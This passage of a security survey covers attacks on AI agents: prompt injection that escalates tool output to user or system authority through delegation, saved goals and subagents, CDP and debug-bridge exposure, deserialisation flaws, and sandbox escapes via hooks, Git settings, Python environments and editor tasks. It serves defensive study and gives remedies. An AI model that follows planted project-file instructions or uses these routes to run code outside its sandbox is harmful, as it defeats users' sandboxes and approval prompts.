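CVE-2022-3168 affected reverse forwarding. Normally, the computer sets up a route before the phone uses it, but the vulnerable version also accepted requests for routes that nobody on the computer had set up. A malicious daemon could therefore make the computer connect to any address and port the computer could reach, and to local services that don't use the network. Rad ran both sides on Google Cloud and obtained an access token for the victim machine's account, because the request to the cloud service that issues these tokens came from that machine. The computer was a confused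 deputy, and its place on the network was the ambient authority. The release notes from Android (2022) list the fix as "Reject unexpected reverse forward requests."

Anyone who looks up this flaw by number may conclude that it never existed. CIRCL's *CVE-2022-3168 (GCVE-0-2022-3168)* (2023) shows that Google rejected the number as unused in March 2023. The same page includes a Red Hat record that lists the other flaw's title under this number. Checking the installed version of ADB is more reliable than searching for the number.

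These attacks need a stronger attacker than the one in the test of five agents, because an ordinary app can't normally replace the phone's daemon. Rad's main concern was automated systems and malware labs that run arbitrary Android apps. The risk seems similar for an agent that tests unknown apps or connects to a phone run by someone else. In both attacks, the client trusted the device to follow the protocol, and the fixes make the host check the device's replies and requests.

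### Browser debugging protocols

The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) does for Chrome roughly what ADB does for a phone. It lets another program inspect pages, run scripts in them and control the browser. Agents often use it through a library such as Playwright or through an MCP server.

Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Frontend Security Policy & Threat Model* assumes that the page under inspection may be hostile. Chrome's developer tools have to display the page's data without giving the page power over the browser or the operating system. A flaw that lets a page insert HTML into the tools' interface counts as high severity. The four phone agents lacked a comparable separation, since text from the screen could become a command on the host.

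The policy protects against a hostile page but doesn't cover developers who are tricked into connecting to a malicious debugging port. It assumes that the developer chose a trustworthy browser to connect to, and that assumption can fail for an agent that uses a remote browser.

As with CVE-2022-3168, a flaw in OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, let the controlled side choose where the controlling side connected. *CVE-2026-41372*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how a hostile remote browser could answer OpenClaw's request for connection details with an address on the operator's own computer. OpenClaw blocked such addresses but missed an alternative way of spelling them, so it could send its authenticated control traffic to a local service and expose the state of a browser on that computer. Version 2026.4.2 fixed the check.

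Playwright's *BrowserType* documents a legitimate version of that power, an option that lets a remote browser use the network of the computer controlling it. The option is off unless the developer supplies rules for which addresses the browser may reach. A rule that allows every address would give a hostile browser much of what Rad's malicious phone obtained, but the developer would have chosen to allow it.

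#### What an exposed port grants

Playwright can also run a browser server that other programs connect to. Its documentation warns that any process or web page that knows the server's secret path can "take control of the OS user", meaning it gains the powers of that person's account. By default, the server accepts connections only from the same machine and uses an unguessable path.

An open CDP port gives access to the browser's data, which may include signed-in sessions. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that criminals increasingly used remote debugging to steal Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites. Since version 136, Chrome has ignored the command-line settings that start remote debugging for the user's default profile. Developers have to use a separate profile, whose data is encrypted with a different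 key.

Google later added another way for agents to reach the everyday profile. Chrome for Developers' *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* states that a connected agent can access all data in the profile, including open tabs, cookies and stored website data. The feature is useful because the agent can work on a page the user has already signed in to. According to Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025), the user has to enable remote debugging and approve each session, and Chrome displays a banner while the session is active. Like the key dialog on an Android phone, these safeguards control which program can connect, but they don't protect against a hostile page that the approved agent reads afterwards.

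Web pages may also try to reach the control port directly. OpenClaw's browser extension passed CDP messages through a service on the user's computer. Mondoo's *GHSA-mr32-vwc2-5j6h* explains that the service checked whether a connection came from the same machine but didn't require a secret. A website open in the user's browser passed this check, because the browser was on that machine too. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026), the site could steal session cookies and run scripts in other tabs. The flaw affected installations with the extension enabled, and version 2026.2.1 fixed it. For browser control, OpenClaw now requires a shared secret as well as a local connection, and generates the secret if the user hasn't set one.

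GitLab's *CVE-2026-54309* (2026) describes a similar fault in the workflow tool n8n, whose browser-control server for agents required no authentication when it ran over HTTP. Any website the user visited could start a session, and if n8n's browser extension was connected, the site could control the user's real browser profile. The server needs to authenticate each caller, since a request from the user's computer may still come from an untrusted website.

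According to the NixOS security tracker, another OpenClaw component, the relay for its sandboxed browser, listened on every network interface rather than only locally, so attackers outside the sandbox's intended boundary could reach CDP. The developers fixed this in version 2026.4.10.

Authentication doesn't limit what a permitted caller can do. Vitest, a tool for testing web software, has settings that can forbid its browser interface from writing files or running code. But the interface also forwarded raw CDP commands, which those settings didn't restrict. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53633* (2026) reports that a caller could use CDP to overwrite a project's configuration and run code on the host, even when the settings forbade both. Such restrictions work only if they also cover the debugging protocol, or if the tool stops forwarding raw commands and offers only the operations its users need.

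## How does tool output gain authority inside the orchestrator?

Even if a worker can't reach any debugging interface, the text it returns can gain authority inside the orchestrator if the orchestrator mislabels that text or the orchestrator's code wrongly parses part of it as syntax.

### Origin level and assigned level

He and colleagues study the labelling fault, which they call instruction privilege escalation. They order their three instruction levels like this:

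tool < user < system-effective

The user level includes any task that the scaffold presents as the user's request, whoever wrote it. "System-effective" covers everything a scaffold places above ordinary user messages, including system prompts, developer instructions and custom subagents' standing instructions. These differ in strength, but all can constrain user requests. A message's format alone doesn't determine its level. For example, Anthropic's interface puts tool results inside user messages but marks them as results, so they count as tool level.

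Each piece of content c then has two levels. The origin level, P(c), is the one at which c first enters the agent, and it stays fixed. The assigned level, P_har(c), is the one the scaffold gives c when it builds the input for a particular call to the model. Escalation has occurred if, at some later call,

P_har(c) > P(c).

In tool-to-user escalation, for instance, P(c) = tool and P_har(c) = user. Escalation means only that the text rises in rank, so the text may be harmless, or the model may ignore it.

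The origin level depends on how text enters, so the same file can start at different levels. A README that the agent opens with a file-reading tool enters at the tool level. Codex automatically loads AGENTS.md and presents it at the user level, while the coding agents Kimi and OpenCode load it as system-effective. A stranger who writes AGENTS.md therefore gets a high instruction level from the start. This isn't escalation under the definition, because the text's level never rises, but the stranger gains as much influence as escalation would give. The definition covers cases where the scaffold loses track of a source and doesn't address whether the scaffold should have loaded the file.

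### How ordinary features lose provenance

As the Codex example showed, delegation loses provenance because the subagent receives its task as a user message, with no record that a model wrote the task or took its wording from a file.

Saved goals work similarly. The agent stores a goal, and the scaffold sends it back as a user message on later turns until the agent finishes or gives up. A scheduled task does the same after a delay, which makes an attack harder to trace because the harmful action may come long after the text was planted.

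Text can also gain the highest level of authority. If material from a project file ends up in a custom subagent's configuration, the scaffold later loads it as that subagent's standing instructions. Skills, which are packages of instructions that a user or agent installs, can gain authority at both levels, because the scaffolds load a skill's description as system-effective and its body as a user message.

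None of these features is a mistake in itself, and a subagent that treated its task only as data would be useless. But implementations differ in important ways. Qwen Code's scaffold, for example, only reminds the agent that a goal exists. The agent has to fetch the goal's text with a tool call, so the text should keep tool-level authority.

### The test of six coding scaffolds

He and colleagues tested six coding scaffolds, each with one model. The agent had to set up and launch a harmless to-do application from a project that the attacker controlled. The 13 attack objectives included stealing credentials, deleting a database and opening remote access to the computer. All hostile text had to enter at the tool level, and the harmful code had to be readable so that disguised code couldn't explain a success.

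For comparison, the researchers first tried three existing attack techniques that leave the text at the tool level, with up to ten attempts each. They then tried tool-to-user escalation through delegation. The table gives the results when the scaffold ran every tool call without review.

| Scaffold | Model | Objectives reached at tool level | Objectives reached after escalation | Escalation attack, success per attempt |
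|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Automatic permission review, in which another model approves or blocks an agent's actions, did not prevent the attacks on the three scaffolds that offer it.

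The paper's headline figure for tool-to-user escalation, a mean success rate of 97.3 percent, counts only attempts in which the text had already reached the user level, so it excludes those in which the main agent never passed the text on. Over all attempts, the paper's rates for the same nine combinations of scaffold and permission setting average about 65 percent. The clearest example of the difference is Claude Code without review, where the main agent usually didn't delegate the harmful step, but whenever it did, the subagent carried it out.

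The tool-to-system escalation attack had two stages. The attacker first had to get a malicious custom subagent installed, which succeeded in 46.2 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the scaffold. The subagent then had to act when the user made an ordinary request, which it did in 80.3 percent of attempts when its instructions referred to harmful code in a separate file. For Claude Code with permission review, multiplying the rates for the two stages gives an overall success rate of roughly 35 percent, assuming the stages are independent.

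When the subagent's instructions openly described the harmful behaviour, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration. It succeeded in none on Claude Code and all 13 on OpenCode, so a high instruction level doesn't make every model obey.

The researchers also tested saved goals in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. All four routes reached all 13 objectives, which suggests that delegation is not the only cause of the problem.

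The jump from 0 to 13 objectives probably overstates the effect of the label. The comparison attacks were worded differently from the escalation attacks, and a subagent starts with a fresh context and a narrow task, which may make it less likely to inspect a file before running it. A better test would give the subagent the same text marked as tool output. The experiments also seem to have stopped at the first success for each objective, so "13 of 13" is the result for an attacker who can try several times.

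### Why training cannot repair a wrong label

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a model's error of treating untrusted tool content as an instruction. Training models to respect message roles can make this error rarer.

Suppose a user asks a subagent to delete a test database, and in another session the main agent forwards the same request from a stranger's file. If the scaffold labels both as user messages and the rest of the context matches, the subagent gets identical input in the two sessions. It reads the label correctly in both cases, so no amount of training can teach it to obey one request and refuse the other. Training it to distrust user messages would make it refuse real users, and training it to respect roles more strictly would make the problem worse by giving the false label more weight.

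Training still helps when a request is suspicious no matter who makes it. Claude Code's refusals in the test with openly harmful instructions are an example. But many dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, are legitimate when the right person asks for them.

### Relabelling bugs in a released agent

The developers of OpenClaw, a personal agent, have fixed several faults of this kind. In one, OpenClaw stored messages sent between agent sessions under the user role, with no record of their source. According to Miggo's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645*, a delegated or internal session could therefore give another session instructions that appeared to come from the user. This could lead to privileged actions if a workflow relied only on the user role to determine authority. Version 2026.2.13 fixed the flaw.

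Four advisories from April 2026 describe text rising to the system level:

- Output from background tasks entered the conversation as trusted system events, according to GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026). Version 2026.4.8 fixed this.
- Messages from outside services that wake the agent entered the same trusted channel. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) notes that the sender had to be authenticated. The fix came in the same version.
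- Details supplied by external hooks, which notify the agent of events elsewhere, could also become trusted system events. CIRCL's *GHSA-7G8C-CFR3-VQQR* (2026) reports that version 2026.4.10 cleans the hook names and marks these events as untrusted.
- Output from some scheduled runs lost its untrusted label on the way to the main session. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887*, version 2026.4.20 preserves the label and passes it along with the output.

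GitLab's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) rates the last of these as low severity because a wrong label strengthens prompt injection but doesn't by itself bypass the sandbox or the rules on tool use. That seems fair for an agent with tight rules, but a wrong label does more harm when an agent has few rules and depends more on its model's judgement.

The scheduled-run advisory also shows why such bugs may recur. Events were trusted unless the code explicitly marked them untrusted, so forgetting one setting made the text trusted. If events had been untrusted by default, forgetting the setting would probably have caused nothing worse than an agent ignoring a legitimate notice.

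### When output imitates the orchestrator's markers

In these cases, the orchestrator's developers assigned the wrong role. Pasquini and colleagues audited twelve penetration-testing agents. In one of them, STRIX, the worker's output could change where a label applied.

Most model providers offer a structured interface that puts each tool result in its own typed field. STRIX instead wrote calls and results as text between tags and used only string matching to separate a result from the rest of the conversation. If the worker's output contained the tag that closes a result, the text after it could fall outside the result and reach the model with the user role. An attacker who already ran code in the worker could therefore address the model as if they were the user. The fix is to use the provider's structured interface or, failing that, to escape the tags in any output before wrapping it.

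In STRIX, text outside the wrapper really has the user role, so the model has less reason to be suspicious of it than of text that merely looks like a user message. He and colleagues tested such a forgery as one of their comparison attacks, and it reached at most 3 of 13 objectives on any scaffold, because the models often recognised the fake markers.

Pasquini and colleagues nevertheless call this a minor concern, since it influences the model without running any code on the orchestrator. STRIX was also the only one of the twelve agents from which they found no reliable way to steal secrets. They worry more about orchestrator code that processes worker output directly. Examples include shell commands built from screen text, as in the phone agents, and code involving deserialisers, templates, database queries and logs.

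### Saved data that comes back as objects

Programs serialise data by turning it into text or bytes for storage, and later deserialise it to rebuild the original. Agent frameworks do this constantly with conversation histories and intermediate results. A deserialiser may create live objects, which is dangerous because creating an object can run code.

LangChain, a framework for building agents, marks its own serialised objects with a reserved key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) reports that LangChain's functions for saving data failed to escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data, so LangChain treated the data as one of its own objects when reloading it. An attacker could use this to extract secrets, such as API keys, from the orchestrator's environment variables, or to create objects that contact the network or touch files. The attacker couldn't create arbitrary code objects, because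 only classes from LangChain's own packages were available.

The most common route started with prompt injection, which influenced extra fields in the model's reply. A streaming feature then saved and reloaded those fields during normal operation. The attacker therefore didn't need access to the data store, and an application that trusted only data it had saved itself was still vulnerable.

The fix escaped the key, restricted loading to an allowlist of classes, stopped reading secrets from the environment by default, and blocked a template language that can execute code. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the fixed versions as 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

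That repair left gaps. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reports that some older parts of LangChain still loaded data with an allowlist that admitted every LangChain class, and that the check on secret markers could miss some hostile data. The affected features were message history and two kinds of streaming, all of which were on the earlier list of vulnerable features. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed both problems. Applications were exposed only if they accepted structured data from outsiders and passed it on without checking its form.

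LangChain's companion LangGraph had a more dangerous fault in the component that saves an agent's progress. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), the component normally used a compact binary format but fell back to a JSON mode if the text contained certain invalid characters. The fallback was meant to keep the agent working when saving failed, but loading data saved in JSON mode could execute code. Docker's *CVE-2025-64439* explains that version 3.0 of the checkpoint package stops custom objects from loading in this mode.

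A later advisory on the same component, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), describes another way that loading could create unexpected objects and run code. The attacker must be able to alter the stored data directly, so the advisory treats the fix as extra protection. Flaws that hostile content can trigger as it passes through the system are more urgent for an agent's designer, because the agent reads hostile content as part of its job.

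### Templates, logs and terminals

A prompt template is a text with slots for values. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) reports that in LangChain, an outsider who could supply the template could reach the internals of Python objects, but one who could only fill in slots could not. The same distinction makes parameterised database queries safe. Developers can avoid the problem by writing the template themselves and letting tool output only fill slots.

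Logs can carry outsiders' text to an agent, though they seem harmless because nobody expects a program to obey them. The security company Eye Security noticed that its OpenClaw assistant, while troubleshooting its own setup, was reading logs that contained text sent by outside clients. OpenClaw had recorded parts of failed connection requests without cleaning them or limiting their length. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) adds that the sender didn't have to be authenticated, only able to reach OpenClaw's central server. Version 2026.2.13 fixed the flaw. OpenClaw's advisory, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk*, says the flaw has little effect if no model reads the logs. But it is natural to ask an agent to debug itself, and the logs it reads to do so become an observation channel.

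Control sequences in a tool's output can make a terminal move the cursor, change colours or hide text. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) found that Claude Code 0.2.76, an early version, didn't filter these sequences from tool descriptions or output. A tool could therefore give the model instructions that the user couldn't see.

The same weakness is more serious in an approval prompt. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) describes how tool titles could carry control sequences into OpenClaw's approval prompts and permission logs, letting untrusted text falsify the terminal display. A user might then approve an action that the screen misrepresented. Because the approval would be genuine, neither the model nor a permission check would have a basis for rejecting it. Version 2026.3.25 cleans the titles before they reach the prompts and logs.

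### What each repair can fix

Structured tool interfaces solve the problem in STRIX because the software no longer searches free text for the end of a result. But a typed field only identifies the kind of message and doesn't prove who sent it. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* describes how agent software from three vendors failed to check this. In Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a caller could put a tool call in the final message of a request, and the software ran the tool although the model had never generated the call. In Google's Agent Development Kit, the confirmation code didn't check that a confirmed call matched the one on record. The remedy is to compare each call with the orchestrator's own records. Developers who use Amazon's open-source Strands kit have to write that check themselves.

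An orchestrator also needs to check results against the commands it authorised. OpenClaw can send commands to other connected machines, which report back as the commands run. Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains that a connected machine could send such a report without enough evidence linking it to a command OpenClaw had authorised. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55348 · Npm · Openclaw*, a compromised machine could use this flaw to reach capabilities that its restricted role should have excluded. Version 2026.5.18 fixed the flaw.

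Strict schemas, which specify in advance what form data may take, work well against the serialisation flaws. In the later LangChain case, GitLab considers applications unlikely to be exposed if they reduce incoming data to a plain string before LangChain handles it. Schemas are less effective against harmful content in a correctly formed string. Pasquini and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool that saves a report under a file name chosen by the model. A name that points outside the reports folder is still a string, so the tool also has to check where the file would go. Similarly, a schema would accept a planted instruction to delete a database as a valid task description.

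Only tracking where text came from addresses relabelling. The simplest rule would be that text never gains more authority than its source had unless the user approves. This is easy to apply when the scaffold copies text unchanged, as with OpenClaw's scheduled output. Delegation is harder, because the main agent usually writes the task in its own words after reading both the user's request and a stranger's file. If everything it writes after opening the file is treated as tool output, the subagent may ignore legitimate work, but treating it as the user's words again lets text from the file gain the user's authority.

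The limited set of message roles makes this worse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current models learn only a few message types during training and treat all instructions within a type as equally privileged. A scaffold has no standard role for a task that a model wrote on a user's behalf, partly from an untrusted file. It can describe the task's source in the message text, but the subagent may not reliably take that description into account.

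Some scaffolds avoid part of the problem by letting only the user create a goal or schedule, which makes the agent less independent. Another approach, used in information-flow systems, is to track the text's provenance in ordinary code that limits which tool calls the text may influence. The subagent can then receive its task as a user message and carry it out, while the code still treats the task as partly written by a third party.

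## How do shared files carry code out of the sandbox?

Tool output passes through the orchestrator, which can label or check it. A file in a shared folder can bypass the orchestrator, because other programs on the host read the folder and act on its contents. A coding agent can usually write anywhere in the project folder, and this can let it run programs on the host.

Many project files specify what software should run. Editors read task files, which list commands for building or testing a project. Git, which records a project's history, reads settings that can name helper programs. Language extensions start the copy of Python that a project supplies. Project files can also define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at a certain event, such as the start of an agent's session. Most of these features were designed on the assumption that a person had written or reviewed the files.

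*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) divides a sandbox's boundary into three layers. Direct execution covers what the agent's own process can run, workspace writes cover the files the agent can create or change, and host trust covers what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. A sandbox typically controls direct execution and limits workspace writes to the project folder. Host trust depends on editors and extensions that the sandbox's developers may not have written.

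A simple condition follows. Let W be the set of files the sandboxed agent can write, including files that don't exist yet. Let X be the set of files that programs outside the sandbox run, or take commands from, without asking the user. A file-based escape is possible unless

W ∩ X = ∅.

Further restricting what the agent's process can run changes neither set. X can also grow without any change to the sandbox, for example when the user installs a new editor extension.

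### A failure in which every program follows its rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a project's documentation, and the project's setup guide contains planted instructions to create a startup task. The task would save a greeting in the user's home folder, where the agent has no permission to write.

| Time | Program | Its rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Agent | Write only inside the project | It reads the guide and adds a task file to the project |
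| Monday 10:00 | Sandbox | Block writes outside the project | It finds nothing to block |
| Monday 10:05 | Orchestrator | Close the sandbox when the work is done | The session ends and the task file stays |
| Tuesday 9:00 | Editor | Run startup tasks in projects the user trusts | It reads the task file and starts the task |
| Tuesday 9:00 | Operating system | Let the user's programs write to the user's folders | The greeting appears in the home folder |

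Each program followed its own rule, so its log would show only permitted actions. The user also wanted to keep anything the agent chose from running outside the sandbox, but no program was responsible for enforcing that. Better monitoring inside the sandbox wouldn't have caught Tuesday's task, because the sandbox had closed the day before.

The user's decision to trust the project didn't help either. It applied to the whole folder and came before the task file existed.

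### The July 2026 series

Cohen and his co-authors work for Pillar Security, which published seven findings in July 2026. They affect four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar sorts the findings into four failure modes:

- project configuration that works as code
- sandboxes that permit everything except a list of known dangers
- lists of "safe" commands that check a command's name but not its arguments
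- privileged local daemons, such as Docker's, that run outside the sandbox

Four of the seven findings involve files that a sandboxed agent wrote and another program ran.

Pillar also sells a product that tracks which files an agent wrote and records when another program runs them. The company therefore benefits if customers conclude that watching the agent's process isn't enough. But the vendors confirmed the flaws, including those whose severity they disputed, so Pillar isn't the only source for the technical findings.

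#### A hook and a Python environment

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can read hook settings in the format used by Claude Code, another coding agent. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) showed that Cursor's sandboxed agent could create such a settings file in the project. Cursor's hook engine trusted the file and ran the command in it when the agent's turn ended. The command ran outside the sandbox with the user's privileges, without asking for the user's approval.

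According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), a malicious project could also come with the file already in it. Version 3.0.0 fixed the flaw. Cohen attributes it to a habit of treating support for another product's format as a harmless implementation detail, so that security rules cover the editor's own settings folder but not the other product's.

The second case involves virtual environments, which are folders that hold a project's own copy of Python and its add-on packages. Cursor comes with Microsoft's Python extension, which finds these environments and runs the Python program in each to get its version. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the agent could replace that program from inside the sandbox. The extension trusted the replacement and ran it outside the sandbox. Nothing looked wrong to the user because the replacement still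 returned the expected version information.

The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files in it, so protecting folders with the usual names wouldn't have fixed the flaw. Lisichkin tested two folders with unrelated names, and both times the planted program logged that it had been started by the process that runs Cursor's extensions. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) lists the flaw (GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c in Cursor's own advisory) as fixed in version 3.1.2 for macOS.

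#### Git metadata and an editor task

In the other two cases, the developers had protected some dangerous files but missed others.

Cursor's macOS sandbox stopped the agent from writing to Git's usual settings file, which can name programs for Git to run. But the sandbox blocked only the usual path, and Git lets a project keep its metadata in a folder with a different name. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) had the agent create a repository with its settings in such a folder. Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository and ran a routine status check outside the sandbox, which caused Git to start the helper program named in the agent's settings.

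The helper opened the Calculator app. An earlier attempt from inside the sandbox had failed, so this showed that the helper was running outside it. Pillar reports that Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. According to Cohen, the rule protected one spelling of a path when it should have protected whatever Git treats as its settings.

The underlying hazard is older than coding agents. *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* documented it in 2022. Grith, which covers the security of coding agents, reports that a researcher at Manifold Security used the same Git setting, `core.fsmonitor`, to find eight ways to run code across seven coding agents. Four of the eight were still unpatched when the research came out in September 2026.

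Grith also tested two defences against a hostile settings file that arrives with a project. A widely cited safeguard from 2022 didn't stop the command from running, but switching off the helper setting each time the agent calls Git did. Claude Code now does this. An orchestrator that runs Git itself can do the same, without having to recognise hostile settings.

The last case is Antigravity, Google's editor for working with agents. In its Secure Mode, the agent's writing tools cannot change files outside the project or several sensitive files inside it. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, found that the list of sensitive files omitted the one that defines editor tasks. Antigravity inherits a documented VS Code feature that can run a task when a project opens, and another project file can turn off the confirmation prompt.

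The agent wrote the files, and the editor's task runner used them without checking them the next time the user opened the project, much as in the timeline above. The planted text could also get the agent to ask the user to restart the editor, which few people would find suspicious.

### Are these flaws hard to exploit?

Cursor fixed all three of its file-based flaws. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity. The first report was on the task file and the second on the sandbox's list of blocked operations. Google called the issues "difficult to exploit" and said an attack using the second needs social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch either one. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned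 repository is an everyday risk for people who use these tools.

Google's reason has some support. The published demonstrations gave the agent its instructions directly, and Pillar doesn't report how often the same instructions would work if hidden in a README. Some models resist planted text, but He and colleagues' delegation attacks showed that this resistance is unreliable.

How hard the model is to fool also matters more for the urgency of a fix than for whether the sandbox works. A sandbox is meant to protect users when the model has already been fooled. If it fails then, users who enabled it to guard against untrusted projects have less protection than they think.

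Pillar lists the Docker finding, which affected three tools, as fixed. But Vaughan (2026), in an article also called *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reports that only Cursor patched it. OpenAI classified the report as informational, and Gemini CLI's documentation describes the behaviour as intended.

### When the file configures the agent itself

In Pillar's cases, the program that trusted the file was usually part of the editor. The security company Cymulate studied a related problem in which the agent's own program reads the file. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber call this a configuration-based sandbox escape. Code inside the sandbox changes a file that controls the agent, and the agent's program loads that file outside the sandbox the next time it starts. They assume the attacker can already run code or steer tool calls inside the sandbox.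 Like Pillar, Cymulate has a commercial interest, since it sells simulations of these attacks.

This category overlaps with Pillar's but is mostly narrower. The vendor also has less excuse here, because it controls both the sandbox and the program that reads the settings. The researchers found the problem in three command-line agents.

Claude Code's sandbox on Linux made the project's settings file read-only, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have one. Code in the sandbox could therefore create the file with a hook that would run on the host in a later session. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-25725, in version 2.1.2, 16 days after receiving the report.

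In Codex CLI, the file-editing tool could create the project's settings folder if it was missing. One setting in that folder specifies a command to run after each turn, for example to show a desktop notification. That command ran outside the sandbox even when the sandbox was enabled.

OpenAI closed the report as informational, arguing that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings need the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues answered that prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and that no approval prompt appeared when the folder didn't already exist. They say their video shows this, and that OpenAI never responded to the rebuttal. OpenAI's argument about scope has the same problem as Google's reason for its downgrade. Repeating the test on the affected version would settle the factual dispute about approval.

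Besides sharing the project, Gemini CLI's sandbox gave the container write access to the user's personal settings folder. On Linux, a hook planted there could therefore run on the host in any later session, whatever the project. The folder also held the user's Google login token, which code in the container could read and send away immediately. Google acknowledged the report in January 2026 but had released no fix when the researchers published in April.

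Another Gemini CLI flaw could be exploited without an agent writing anything. On Windows, Gemini CLI looked in the project folder for the software that starts its sandbox. An attacker could put a program with the expected name there, and Gemini CLI would run it on the host before any sandbox existed. The fix is to start system programs only from their full, trusted paths.

### Folders shared with a container

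Code can still escape a worker's container if the container shares a writable folder with something more trusted. Pasquini and colleagues found three examples of this among the penetration-testing agents they audited.

PentestGPT uses Claude Code as its orchestrator. It keeps Claude Code's settings in a Docker volume, a storage area that outlasts the container, so users don't have to log in again after every restart. But the account that runs the agent's commands also owns the volume. An attacker who controlled the worker could add a hook to the settings, and the orchestrator would run it before the first tool call of every later session. The attacker would then have lasting control of the orchestrator, but not yet of the host, because PentestGPT runs Claude Code inside the container.

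PentestAgent shares a settings folder on the operator's computer with its container. The part of PentestAgent that runs on the host reads a list of tool servers from that folder and starts them. An attacker in the container could add an entry to the list, and the host would start the program it named at the next launch. That program would run on the host under the operator's account and inherit the API keys.

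RedAmon gives its worker write access to a shared folder on the host's disk that contains the source code of RedAmon's tool servers. If an attacker changes that code, the change remains when the operator deletes the worker and builds a new one, and the new worker loads the altered code as it starts. The attacker gains persistence, which means keeping control across restarts, but not privilege escalation, because RedAmon never runs that code outside the worker.

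PentestAgent and RedAmon both let the worker change files on the host's disk, but only PentestAgent had a program on the host that acted on them. In the condition above, RedAmon's files were in W but not in X. Persistence still matters for a penetration-testing agent, since its next job may be for another client. Replacing the worker between jobs should remove anything the last target left behind, but changes to these files remain.

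### Three remedies

#### Read-only configuration

Making configuration files read-only takes them out of W. This works best for the agent's own settings, because the vendor knows where they are and the agent rarely has a good reason to change them. The Claude Code flaw shows that the protection also has to cover files that don't exist yet. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend protecting the path whether or not the file exists, if necessary by creating an empty placeholder. PentestGPT could keep its settings where the worker's account can't write.

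Path rules are less reliable for the rest of a project. In the Git and Python cases, putting the same kind of file somewhere else got around the rules, or would have. In Antigravity, the list was missing one entry. Lisichkin considers a list of permitted files safer than a list of forbidden ones, but expects that it would be harder to maintain and would interrupt real work. Users do ask coding agents to set up Python environments and edit build tasks.

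Read-only access also doesn't protect secrets from being read. It would have stopped an attacker from changing Gemini CLI's settings, but code in the container could still have read the login token file, which shouldn't have been there.

#### One-way transfer

Pasquini and colleagues recommend that the worker and orchestrator share no folders. When the worker finishes a file, the agent calls a tool that copies it into an isolated folder on the orchestrator's side. Every file then passes through one point, where software can inspect it or a person can approve it.

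This would have prevented the PentestAgent and RedAmon flaws, because the worker could not have accessed the folders involved. The program that copies the files still has to check where each one will go, as the file-pull flaw in Android's debug bridge showed.

A code editor would benefit less from the transfer, because its users want the agent's changes to appear in the project they have open, where the editor's extensions will read them as before. The transfer helps only if no automatic tool watches the receiving folder, or if the inspection rejects files that can trigger execution. Whoever designs the inspection must know which files those are, which the designers of the read-only rules did not. Unlike a path rule, though, an inspection can examine all of the agent's changes together after the agent has stopped writing.

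#### Approval before execution

The remaining option is to let the agent write the file but require the user's approval before anything runs it. Cohen proposes that the approval prompt name both the command and the file it came from. In the Cursor case, the user would have seen that the command came from a newly created settings file.

The user also needs to know what the command does. In Cohen's demonstration, the hook started a script in a second file that the agent had also written, so the user could learn little from reading the command. An approval should therefore cover the contents of every project file the command uses, and expire if any of them changes.

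Lisichkin's *The Agent Security Paradox* (2026) describes a Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-22708, that let an attacker alter environment variables, the settings that programs receive when they start. A harmless command that the user had approved could then run the attacker's code.

Asking for approval works well for hooks and startup tasks because they run at clear moments and the user can recognise them as commands. It works poorly in the Python case because a prompt asking whether the editor may check a project's Python version would look routine, and most people would probably accept it. Lisichkin suggests turning off the automatic search or preventing the agent from changing the files that make up an environment.

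#### Removing the host's trust

All three remedies try to control files on their way to a program that trusts them. The alternative is to reduce X. Cohen prefers to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, so that a hook gives the agent no authority it didn't already have. Pillar recommends the same for other helper programs where possible. RedAmon's tool servers already work this way, so the altered code never reached the host.

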